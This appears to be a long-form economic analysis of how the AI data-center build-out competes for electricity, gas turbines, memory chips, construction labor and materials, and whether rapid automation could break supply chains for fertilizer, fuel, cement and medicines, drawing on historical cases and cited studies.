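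The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, down from Epoch AI's estimate of roughly sixfold for 2023. The amount of work AI agents can do on the world's chips grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips suit that work better. AI output can therefore grow much faster than the industry's use of power and materials.

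### Electricity

Data centers used a little over 4% of US electricity in 2023 and probably use about 6% now. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects 11.8% for 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Data centers are concentrated in a few places. In Virginia they used over a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023, the Richmond Fed reports.

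Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that data centers have raised wholesale electricity prices, the prices utilities pay, by 2 to 6% on average nationwide. For each hour and region, their model switches on power stations from the cheapest to the most expensive until supply meets demand, and the last one sets the price. They ran the model with and without data centers and compared the prices. The increase was over 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centers but has added power stations quickly, it was less than a dollar per megawatt-hour. In October, EconoTimes reported higher figures for the same research, 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia, which probably come from a revised version.

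Much of the extra money went to the owners of power stations that were running anyway. Kay and colleagues estimate that these owners gained $12.6 billion from 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The transformer makers in the example gain in the same way when the price of a transformer rises from $50,000 to $75,000.

Economists disagree about whether data centers raise household electricity bills. In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) matched data center openings from 2010 to 2024 with each utility's prices. They found that data centers raised residential rates by 2.1%, or about $40 a year for a typical home. At investor-owned utilities, average rates for all customers rose by 5.6%. But according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, another 2026 study, by Watten and colleagues, estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowers residential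 prices by 3.5%.

Developers may choose places where power is cheap, so that study used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which can predict where data centers went but can't have been influenced by today's power prices. Differences in spare grid capacity can help reconcile the two findings. Much of what a household pays covers poles, wires and power stations, and a big new customer on a grid with spare capacity pays part of that cost. On a full grid, the utility has to build more, and everyone pays for it. Meeks and colleagues also find that prices rose less where data centers led to fuller use of the grid.

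Few buyers have gone without power. The US government expects industry to use 1.2% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, and commercial customers, which include data centers, to use 3.7% more, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Some factories may have expanded less than they wanted to, but industry as a whole is not losing access to power.

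### Turbines and transformers

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Data centers probably account for around a third of new orders, directly or through the utilities that serve them. Other buyers are paying more and waiting longer. The cost of building a gas-fired power station has roughly doubled in a few years, and a utility that orders a large turbine today may not receive it until about 2030. CoBank, which lends to rural utilities, expects limited equipment supply to hold back new gas plants and keep electricity expensive for much of the next decade.

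Large transformers also take two years or more to arrive, but data centers are less responsible for that delay. Utilities need transformers to replace equipment from the 1960s and 1970s and to connect wind and solar farms, and nobody has a good estimate of data centers' share of the demand. In 2022, before the AI boom began, American home builders were already waiting many months for the smaller transformers that serve housing developments.

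### Memory chips and the price of a phone

AI has hurt ordinary buyers most in the memory market. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks ordinary memory chips (DRAM) on top of each other to move data faster. Making a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of laptop memory, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces about three for other buyers. Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), and the supply of high-bandwidth memory is starting to limit AI itself.

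Data centers of all kinds now probably take more than half of the world's memory output. Contract prices for ordinary memory more than doubled in the year to late 2025. Phone and laptop makers have responded by raising prices or putting less memory in their cheaper models. The Richmond Fed notes that cars, televisions and smart appliances need the same chips. Memory is a larger part of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one, so people with the least money are the most likely to have been priced out.

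*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that prices for such inputs and for software have risen enough to raise headline inflation. These increases would have little effect on most of the four essential industries. The computers that control an ammonia plant, for example, need a few hundred dollars' worth of memory, and the owner would readily pay ten times that.

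The danger for such a plant would be that it could not buy memory at any price. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about the AI industry's supplies, arguing that a more expensive input barely changes the cost of the product, so the threat is losing the input altogether. Three firms supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and any of them could also decide to drop its smaller customers.

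### Electricians and builders

Goldman Sachs estimates that the kinds of construction work involved in data centers have gained 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than the general trend in construction would predict, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Those 319,000 jobs are about 4% of all construction jobs, and the share must be far higher among electricians, who do much of the work on data centers. *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market* (Sen 2026) finds that essentially all the net job growth in construction and manufacturing in 2026 came from four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related projects.

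Goldman's economists found that contractors' gross margins on data centers are more than twice those on projects outside the technology industry, which gives contractors good reason to prefer data centers. They conclude that data centers are pulling resources away from other building, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). Over the past year, spending on other nonresidential construction, excluding power, fell by 13% after adjusting for costs. Spending on factories fell by 22%, according to Furman.

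But those declines have other causes too. Companies are finishing the chip and battery plants that government subsidies encouraged, office workers work from home more often than before the pandemic, and interest rates are high. If data centers were taking workers from other builders, builders would also have more unfilled jobs. NAHB's *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026), from the home builders' association, reports that construction job openings fell in August, even though data center construction was up 46% from a year earlier. That suggests the boom is mostly employing people who would otherwise have less work. Still, a contractor in Virginia or Texas could be unable to find an electrician while an electrician in Ohio is looking for a job.

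### Cement, steel and copper

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that an AI data center campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt of power it can draw. At that price, the above-trend spending in Furman's figures would pay for about ten one-gigawatt campuses a year. Each might have 400,000 square meters of floor. The table assumes one cubic meter of concrete and 100 kilograms of steel per square meter of floor, and 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a figure from an older data center in Chicago.

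| Material | One campus | Ten campuses a year | Share of the market | Share with 100 campuses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 125,000 tonnes | 1.25 million tonnes | 1.5% of US output | 15% |
| Steel | 40,000 tonnes | 0.4 million tonnes | 0.5% of US output | 5% |
| Copper | 27,000 tonnes | 0.27 million tonnes | 1% of world use | 10% |

Building new power stations and lines could double these rough figures. Even then, other buyers of cement and steel should hardly be affected. The cement industry could probably supply the extra cement from kilns it already has. Copper supply is tighter because a new mine takes well over a decade to open. Copper prices reached records in early 2026, but accidents at big mines and American tariffs contributed more to the rise than data centers did.

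Robots use even less material. A humanoid robot weighs around 60 kilograms, so ten million of them would weigh less than 1% of a year's output of cars. That is hundreds of times more robots than companies sold in 2025. Magnets are the exception. At about 3 kilograms per robot, ten million robots would need roughly a tenth of the world's current output of strong rare-earth magnets, which also go into electric cars and wind turbines. China does most of the rare-earth processing.

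### Fertilizer, fuel, medicines and housing

The estimates above cover prices, jobs and construction, but they can be used to calculate the effect on a fertilizer or cement plant. An ammonia plant uses about a third of a megawatt-hour of electricity per tonne. An increase of $5 per megawatt-hour, about what Kay and colleagues find for the Virginia region, would add less than $2 to the cost of a tonne of ammonia, which sells for about $500. A tonne of cement takes about a tenth of a megawatt-hour, so its cost would rise by about 50 cents.

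Gas matters more. Gas-fired stations supplying ten new gigawatt campuses would burn a little over 1% of US gas production. Each $1 rise in the price of a million BTUs of gas adds about $35 to the cost of a tonne of ammonia, or 7% of its price. Ten campuses alone are unlikely to raise gas prices by a dollar, but several years of such growth might. For now, exporters of liquefied gas are much bigger competitors for the fuel, since they buy about a seventh of US production.

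Ammonia plants and refineries also compete with data centers for electricians and pipefitters during their repair shutdowns. A shutdown that takes 1,000 contractors five 60-hour weeks at $100 an hour costs $30 million in labor. If data centers drove the rate up by a fifth, an ammonia plant would pay $6 million more, or $1.50 a tonne over the four million tonnes it might make before the next shutdown. The plant can easily afford to outbid a data center, though its managers would have to book the crew early and might have to delay the work.

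Generic drug makers are less able to compete with data centers for workers and equipment. Both need clean-room contractors, electricians and switchgear, which a drug maker would use to add a second sterile line so that a single flood or failed inspection couldn't stop its production. Generic drug makers already earn too little from these drugs to justify that investment, and higher building costs make it even harder to justify. Going without a second line wouldn't reduce the supply of cisplatin this year, but it would leave the supply vulnerable to disruption for longer.

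Housing has the clearest link to the build-out. Fortune (2025) reported in August a worry that data centers would make it harder to build housing. Builders might lose workers, but the fall in job openings is evidence against that. They might wait longer for transformers, as some have. They and their customers might also pay more to borrow. Furman argues that the boom came when the economy had little slack, so the Federal Reserve has to keep interest rates higher, which holds back housing. Goldman puts the direct effect on corporate borrowing at only 0.05 percentage points. If mortgage rates rose by as much, the monthly payment on a $400,000 loan would rise by about $13.

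### The case that supply will catch up

Optimists mainly argue that high prices encourage producers to expand, which moves a market from the second row of the transformer table to the third, and that imports let the United States build with fewer of its own resources. Furman estimates that the build-out has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because imports met most of the demand. Goldman's economists conclude that people exaggerate both how much AI adds to growth and how much it crowds out. They estimate that higher borrowing costs reduce other investment by about $10 billion, compared with AI investment of about $600 billion by their narrower definition.

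Texas is the best example of supply catching up, and the PJM grid, which covers all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, is the best counterexample. PJM uses auctions to pay power stations to be available in a future year. Data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, according to the grid's independent market monitor (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Yet the July 2026 auction produced less reserve capacity than PJM wanted, by a wider margin than before (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

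The price in that auction had reached a legal cap. The cap protects households from higher bills, but it also keeps the price from rising enough to attract more supply or persuade more customers to cut their use. Removing it might not help much soon, because developers of gas plants still have to wait for turbines. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that consumer advocates and the market monitor have asked PJM to delay its December auction until it takes data centers out of its forecast. They argue that going ahead would needlessly cost customers billions of dollars and would threaten reliability.

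Imports leave American workers free for other jobs, but they don't increase the supply of an input that is scarce everywhere. When an American company buys Korean memory, buyers in other countries may get less, just as Germany's purchases of liquefied natural gas in 2022 left less for Pakistan and Bangladesh.

### If the build-out were ten times larger

If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be ten times larger in about two and a half years. The electricity those chips use would take about four years to grow tenfold, because chips do roughly 40% more computing per watt each year.

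Spending ten times the current above-trend amount would be hard to pay for. It would take 13% of GDP, while all US private investment outside data centers, including housing, is 16.1%. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, and even that would make the build-out larger relative to the economy than the railroad, electrification or highway booms. The 183 gigawatts of capacity he projects would, if run all the time, use about as much electricity as all American homes use today.

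Building a hundred gigawatts of data centers a year would add about 16% to US electricity use every year and require over three million extra construction workers, in an industry that employs about eight million. Idle workers and kilns could no longer supply most of the labor and cement. Kay and colleagues model a smaller expansion, in which developers finish by 2028 everything they have announced and run it at full capacity. In their model, wholesale electricity prices rise by around 50%, and in many hours there isn't enough generation to meet demand.

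In the transformer example, a tenfold increase raises data centers' demand to 300 a month. While the plants are near capacity, utilities and builders stop buying when the price reaches $150,000, and data centers still get only 120. After the plants expand, the price settles at $110,000, and utilities and builders get 40 instead of 100. Expanding the plants nearly solved the problem at today's scale, but it doesn't at ten times that scale.

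Data center developers would also cut back as their costs rose, which would limit how much they took from other producers. Fertilizer plants, refineries and drug makers with healthy margins could still outbid them for small amounts of power, memory and labor, and would pass the cost on. But a gas price high enough to ration gas between power stations and ammonia plants would raise food prices, and poor countries that import fertilizer would be the first to buy less of it. Governments could reserve gas, grid connections and transformers for essential users, as some already do with fuel in an emergency. If robots could do electrical and construction work by then, the worker shortage would ease, though the robots would need power and copper too.

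## Could fast automation itself break a supply chain?

Claim A concerns the effects of automating a fertilizer plant, its suppliers or its customers, rather than the effects of other projects, such as data centers that bid up the price of gas or electricians. If companies replaced people with machines very quickly, suppliers might drop customers they expected to lose anyway. Operators might forget how to run equipment that normally runs itself, and one faulty program might stop many plants at once. Displaced workers might also be unable to afford goods that the plants were still making, although that would not be a break in supply.

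### Suppliers who leave

Between 1989 and 1996, official output fell by more than half in ten of the fifteen countries that had made up the Soviet Union. Much activity had moved off the books, but a study that adjusted for this still estimated a 35% fall from 1989 to 1994. Standard theory predicts that output would rise, because central planning had wasted a great deal and free markets should have wasted less.

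Blanchard and Kremer (1997), in *Disorganization*, blame how the planners had set up supply chains. A factory often had only one supplier for each input, and the planners could punish a supplier that didn't deliver. When planning ended, the punishment stopped immediately, but many factories still had only one supplier for each input.

In their main model, a factory needs *n* inputs, each from a different supplier. If it gets them all, it makes goods worth 1 per supplier, and if one is missing it makes nothing. Each supplier also has an outside offer, which could be anything from zero up to a limit *C*, with every amount equally likely. The factory knows the limit but can't tell who is bluffing about an offer, so it names one price, *p*, for everybody. A supplier stays if the price beats its outside offer, which has a probability of *p/C*. The factory's expected profit is then

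*n(1 − p) × (p/C)ⁿ*

A higher price keeps more suppliers but leaves less profit. Profit is highest at *p = n/(n + 1)*, so the factory offers 0.67 to each of two suppliers or 0.91 to each of ten. If *C* is below that price, the factory pays *C* and every supplier stays. The table applies Blanchard and Kremer's formulas with *C* at 1.2, which makes the best outside offers slightly better than the old chain.

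| Suppliers | Chance that one stays | Chance that all stay | Chance that staying would be worth more in total | Average total output (1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 31% | 94% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 67% | 20% | 99% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 76% | 6% | Nearly 100% | 0.63 |

With ten suppliers, each has a 0.76 chance of accepting, but the factory needs all ten, and the chance that they all accept is only 0.06 (0.76¹⁰). The last column includes what the suppliers earn after they leave. Total output falls by more than a third even though every supplier is free to choose and nothing has damaged the factory. Output recovers only as the outside offers improve, and with four suppliers it returns to its old level when *C* reaches about 2.

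Another version of the model replaces the suppliers with key employees, who must decide whether to leave before they know what their colleagues will do. Suppose losing any one of them cuts output per worker from 1 to 0.2, their pay depends on output, and the best outside offer is worth 1.01. Expected output per worker is 0.92 if the firm needs two such people, but only 0.21 if it needs three. With three, it would be 0.97 if they could see their colleagues' decisions first, so nearly all of the drop comes from each person's fear that somebody else will leave. A firm with enough cash can prevent this by promising to pay each of them even if others leave. If they believe the promise, they all stay and the firm pays nothing extra.

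To test the theory, Blanchard and Kremer collected output figures for 159 goods in seven former Soviet republics, Albania and Macedonia, mostly for 1992 to 1994. They scored each good's complexity from 0, for a product with a single input, to nearly 1, for a product whose makers spread their spending evenly over many industries. Output fell by 46% on average, and by roughly another 3 to 8 percentage points for a good whose score was one standard deviation (0.16) higher, depending on which other factors they controlled for. Complexity therefore had an effect, but it explains a modest part of the fall.

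Medicines scored 0.92, cement 0.90 and oil refining only 0.24, because refineries spend most of their money on crude oil. The score is a rough guide to danger, since it counts the industries a producer buys from but doesn't measure how hard each supplier would be to replace. Cement plants need many inputs, but most are available from several firms.

In 1992, the year Russia freed most prices, 46% of the Russian industrial firms in one survey said shortages of materials were limiting production. The figure was still 22% in 1995, compared with 3 to 11% in surveys from Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Price controls could explain a high figure in 1991, but they could hardly explain one in 1995. From 1992 on, though, more firms complained of a lack of demand than of a lack of materials, so broken supply chains were not Russia's only problem.

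Later researchers disagree about how much the theory explains. Konings and Walsh (1999), in *Disorganization in the process of transition*, studied 300 Ukrainian firms and found that disorganization had held back those that existed under central planning. Orban (2021) found that the fall in labor contributed far more to the drop in output than capital or firms' productivity did. If missing inputs had been the main cause, productivity should have mattered more, because firms would have produced much less with the workers and machines they still had.

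A fast move to AI would resemble the Soviet collapse in that many firms would expect their partners to change or disappear. Roland and Verdier (1999), in *Transition and the output fall*, model an economy in which all firms look for new partners at once. Output can fall because old links break, because firms put off investing until they have found a long-term partner, and because equipment wears out in the meantime. A drug maker that plans to rebuild its purchasing around AI next year has little reason to pay for a supplier's new equipment now, and the supplier has little reason to do it any favors. Blanchard and Kremer point out that merely expecting better firms to arrive can reduce output at the old ones. Similarly, if a company announces that it will automate an ammonia plant in two years, the operators it needs until then may start looking for other jobs right away.

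The strongest reply is that market economies lack the feature that did the most damage. Most firms can find a second supplier, sign a contract that a court will enforce, and borrow money to pay people who threaten to leave. *Technology is not enough* (Sheffi, 2024) describes how well General Motors adapted after Japan's 2011 earthquake. The company first thought 390 of its parts were affected, but the number rose to 5,830 as it discovered how many of its other suppliers bought from Japan. It faced the closure of all 16 of its plants in under three weeks. By finding hidden stocks, other suppliers and engineering workarounds, it had to close only its small-truck production, for one week.

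This reply is convincing for cement and fuel, but less so for medicines such as amoxicillin, whose few ingredient makers are more like the single suppliers in the model. General Motors also relied on experienced people who knew its products and suppliers well, and a company automating its purchasing department might have recently laid off such people.

China's output rose during its own move to markets. Blanchard and Kremer think this is partly because its industry was less specialized to begin with, and partly because the state kept delivery quotas and continued to support its old firms while new ones grew. A company could take a similar precaution by guaranteeing its old suppliers' contracts and its operators' pay until the new system has run for a while.

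### Operators who forget

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is still the standard account of what automation does to the workers who remain. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong, and Bainbridge argues that watching makes people bad at taking over.

Automation can also erode operators' skills, because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to new settings with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends the process swinging back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over only when conditions are abnormal, which is when the job takes more skill than usual.

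Someone taking over a plant also needs to know what it is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Constant monitoring is difficult too. Experiments show that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. A good control system can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault, so that the readings look normal until the system can no longer compensate.

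Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Most of those operators have now retired.

Better evidence has come since from aviation and medicine. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map or working out which instrument had failed. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The study compared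 periods of only three months each, and the doctors may have been busier in the second, so it doesn't prove that the AI made them worse.

The best-known disaster of this kind is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors worked again within about a minute, but the crew had already pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. They never realized it had stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

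Unlike an airliner in flight, a chemical plant can stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and most ammonia plants and refineries already have it. Shutting down protects the staff and equipment but not the supply, because the plant makes nothing until it restarts, and restarting is among the hardest things its operators do.

Practice can preserve a skill that people rarely need. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand briefly on every shift, or training them on simulators. Airlines train pilots extensively on simulators, and flying is far safer now than it was before autopilots did most of it. European rules require grid operators to test their plans for restoring power. When mainland Spain lost power in 2025, Red Eléctrica's staff had never had to restart the whole grid, but they met nearly all demand within a day.

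The weakness of this reply is the cost of training. Bainbridge observes that the most reliable automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. That spending is hard to justify in a company that automated to save money. Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues that British food companies are already dropping manual procedures as too costly and no longer train staff in overrides they never expect to use. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how many companies have done so.

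AI may also make the operators' lost skills matter less. As of late 2026, it is plausible that a system could diagnose an unusual fault and talk a technician through the repair. People would then have to take over only when the AI itself failed, but it could fail on the same day at every plant that used it.

### One fault at many companies

Suppose three companies make a drug, and each has a 1% chance of being shut down on any given day. If their shutdowns are unrelated, all three are down on one day in a million. If all three depend on the same program and it causes every shutdown, they are all down on one day in a hundred. Average output is the same in both cases, but buyers are left without any supplier 10,000 times as often in the second.

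Sheffi makes the related point that connected computers can all stop working at once, which people hardly ever do. In June 2017, malware that Russia had aimed at Ukraine spread around the world within hours. It shut down the systems that the shipping company Maersk used at 76 ports and on 800 ships. It also hit the drug maker Merck, the food company Mondelēz, FedEx's European subsidiary and some hospitals. Merck had to borrow doses of its HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile because its production had stopped. Staff at the affected companies went back to working by hand while others repaired the computers. Maersk's chairman later said the company had lost only about a fifth of its volume during the ten days of repairs.

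On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers couldn't start properly, and technicians had to repair many of them in person. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. Most airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days because it couldn't work out where its crews were. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, more than half of it in health care and banking. Manufacturers lost very little by comparison.

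Those 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in important places. CrowdStrike's customers had also followed security experts' advice to install a good product and keep it up to date.

Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its own systems at the start of September 2025 to contain a cyberattack. Its factories in Britain and abroad stopped, and it began restarting them on October 8. British car production that September was 27% lower than a year earlier, and the government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help the company and its suppliers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates such events, put the cost to the country at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organizations. Car buyers hardly noticed, because other companies had cars to sell. Those who suffered were mostly workers at small suppliers,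 and some lost their jobs within weeks.

The Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, is a closer match to the essential supply chains. In May 2021 its owner shut it down for about six days after an attack on its business computers. Drivers rushed to fill up, and most filling stations in North Carolina ran out of fuel. Alzuhair gives the example of the meat company JBS, whose plants stopped that same month even though the animals and staff were there.

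| Event | What stopped | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Malware outbreak, 2017 | Maersk's port and ship systems, Merck's vaccine production and much else | About ten days at Maersk, months for some Merck products |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Almost half of the East Coast's fuel supply | About six days to restart, longer at filling stations |
| JBS, 2021 | Meat plants in the United States, Canada and Australia | About four days |
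| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Hours to days at most firms, 97% of machines within six days |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | All the company's car plants | Five weeks to the first restart, about eleven to normal output |

Most of these interruptions were short enough for existing stocks to cover. If a whole industry stopped for as long as Jaguar Land Rover did, the stoppage would outlast the usual stocks of cement, ammonia and most medicines, and sulfur producers would run out within a week.

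In the autumn of 2026, governments warned that attackers were using AI to find more weaknesses faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said an AI-assisted ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure was "highly likely" by 2028 (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, it said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI was mainly concerned about breaches and stolen data, which need not stop a refinery from operating.

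The NCSC still expects defenders to keep the advantage in the long run, because they own their systems, can change them, and can decide what counts as normal behavior. It also says that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. But David Chismon, one of the agency's senior technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which makes this a risky time for companies to connect more of their equipment.

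Engineers also try to keep the computers that run a plant separate from the ones that run the office, so that a problem in the office can't spread to the plant's controls. That separation is valuable, but Colonial's customers still lost supply because the company shut down a working pipeline when it couldn't be sure how far the attack had spread. A factory that uses AI to handle orders, scheduling and dispatch would have less separation, and its staff would know less about how to ship goods without the AI. Regulators could limit the danger of a shared fault by requiring critical producers to use different AI vendors or to test new versions at a few plants first. CrowdStrike began releasing its updates in stages after the outage.

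### Lost wages and full warehouses

A person can go hungry in a country with plenty of food. The economist Amartya Sen made the classic case for this in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), starting with the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. By his figures, Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

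Sen looked at what each group of people could get in exchange for what they had to sell. For a farm laborer this is simple:

*food the laborer can buy = days of work × daily wage ÷ price of food*

In Bengal, wartime spending made many people in Calcutta better off, and they bid up the price of rice. Rural wages rose far less, so laborers, fishermen and village craftsmen could buy only a fraction of what they had bought before. In the Bangladesh famine of 1974, laborers also lost days of work because flooded fields could not be planted. Yet food available per person was higher that year than in any other year from 1971 to 1975.

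Displaced workers would face the same problem, because they would have no wages to buy food. Rich countries have savings, unemployment benefits and food aid, so the result would be hardship rather than famine. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in every deep recession. In the United States, the share of households that had trouble affording enough food rose from 11.1% in 2007 to 14.6% in 2008, as unemployment and food prices rose, even though American farms were still producing.

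Historians have challenged Sen's account of Bengal. Mark Tauger argues that a plant disease ruined much of the 1942 rice crop and that the official figures missed it. Cormac Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortfall, and that the wartime government made it deadly by refusing to send enough grain. If they are right, Bengal is a poor example of famine without a fall in supply. The Bangladesh case depends less on disputed harvest figures, and hardly anyone denies that people who lose their income can starve even when there is plenty of food nearby.

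The usual reply to fears of mass hunger from automation is that robots don't eat, so there would be a total shortage only if output fell. If output doesn't fall, there is enough for everyone, and the remedy is to distribute it differently, for instance through cash transfers. Sen's work supports this reply, since he argued that governments that only measure the food supply will miss famines that happen when there is enough food.

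The reply is mostly right, but it overlooks what happens if replaced workers stay idle. Suppose a machine costs $49,000 a year and replaces a worker who cost $50,000. The company saves $1,000, and the economy gains if the worker finds other useful work. If he stays idle, the economy gets the same work as before, but the chips, power and construction that went into the machine can't be used to make other things. About $49,000 worth of other goods go unmade, and someone has to consume less.

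Economists point out that wages would fall somewhat before companies replaced everybody, so many people would keep working, and that building the machines would itself take a lot of labor. The loss also shrinks as machines get cheaper, and at $5,000 a machine it is a tenth as large. The danger is therefore limited to the period when machines are only just cheap enough to replace people, and arises only if those people can't find anything else to do. Even then, the missing output need not be food or medicine, since American farms produce only about 1% of the country's GDP and households cut back on other things first.

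A lasting loss of purchasing power could still cause a real shortage, because companies make what people can pay for. If enough patients stopped buying a cheap drug, its maker might close the production line and use the space for something more profitable. Patients who were given money a year later couldn't buy the drug until someone rebuilt the line. Giving people money therefore works best while the plants are still running.

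### Which of these has the most evidence behind it?

Lost wages have by far the most evidence. Job losses reduce what people can buy in every recession, and AI could do the same without any new mechanism. But this is weak support for claim A, because the goods are still available.

Shared faults rank first among the ways fast automation could stop production. They have halted ports, hospitals, a pipeline and car plants within the past decade, and official warnings suggest that attacks will become more common. The interruptions have lasted days or weeks, and none has yet caused a long nationwide shortage of an essential good.

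Automation could also disrupt supply by eroding workers' skills. Pilots, and possibly doctors, get worse at tasks that machines do for them. But this evidence is about individuals, and no major shortage of fertilizer, fuel or medicine clearly began because an operator had forgotten how to run the plant.

Broken supplier relationships rank last, even though they may have contributed to the largest fall in output, the Soviet collapse. Economists still dispute how much of that collapse they explain, and most firms in market economies have alternative suppliers, which Soviet factories lacked. Medicines with only one or two makers are the main exception.

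The order could change if the causes combined. Maersk kept most of its cargo moving in 2017 because its staff could still do the work by hand. A company that had automated those jobs and dismissed the staff could take much longer to recover from the same fault.

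## How long does it take to build or replace this capacity?

Baxter got its flooded IV plant running again within months because the building, most of the machines and the trained staff were still there. Replacing a lost plant or building a new one takes years, and customers have to wait. Robot factories also take time to build, which limits how soon machines could take over the work.

### From order to output

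| New capacity | Usual wait for output or delivery | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia plant | 3 to 5 years from the decision to build | Trouble starting up |
| Cement kiln | 3 to 4 years from groundbreaking | Permits for a new site, which can take longer than construction |
| API factory | Roughly 4 to 6 years, including approval | Test batches and inspections |
| Refinery | 3 years at best, often 7 or more | Trouble starting up |
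| Large transformer | 2½ to 4 years from the order | The queue at the factory |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 6 years from the order | The queue at the factory |

In April 2025, CF Industries (2025), the world's largest ammonia producer, announced that it would build an ammonia plant at Blue Point, Louisiana, with two Japanese companies, and that they expected production to start in 2029. A similar project in Abu Dhabi is scheduled to take about three years, from a decision in July 2024 to operation in 2027, according to Zawya's *Fertiglobe expects Abu Dhabi lower carbon ammonia project to start operations*. Digital Refining's *thyssenkrupp Uhde to build world-scale Blue Ammonia plant for QAFCO* (2022) reported that the builders of a plant in Qatar signed their contract in August 2022 and had until early 2026 to finish. Such schedules can slip, as they did for Gulf Coast Ammonia in Texas, which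 was supposed to start in 2023 and made its first sale in March 2025, according to S&P Global.

Cement kilns take nearly as long. Heidelberg Materials began building one in Mitchell, Indiana, in 2019 to replace three old kilns on the same site, and produced its first clinker there in April 2023, after a delay early in the pandemic (Heidelberg Materials 2023). At a new site in Missouri, the Swiss company Holcim started applying for permits in 1999 and hoped to make cement by 2003, but didn't break ground until spring 2006, according to Builder's *Supply Side*. By then it had gone through 40 environmental studies and changed its plans to satisfy eight government agencies. The expected cost had risen from $600 million to $900 million, and the first cement was due in August 2009.

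An API factory is smaller than either of these, but it also has to wait for regulators' approval. Eli Lilly announced an API complex in Lebanon, Indiana, in 2022 and planned to begin production there toward the end of 2026. The Indian company Aurobindo won a government subsidy in early 2021 to make penicillin G, the raw material for amoxicillin's core, and started up its plant in 2024. The company has since struggled to compete with cheaper Chinese penicillin.

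Refinery construction times vary the most. The Chinese company Hengli built a very large refinery in about three years. Dangote's refinery in Nigeria took about seven years from the start of construction to its first diesel in January 2024. Mexico's president opened the Dos Bocas refinery in July 2022, but it produced little fuel until 2024.

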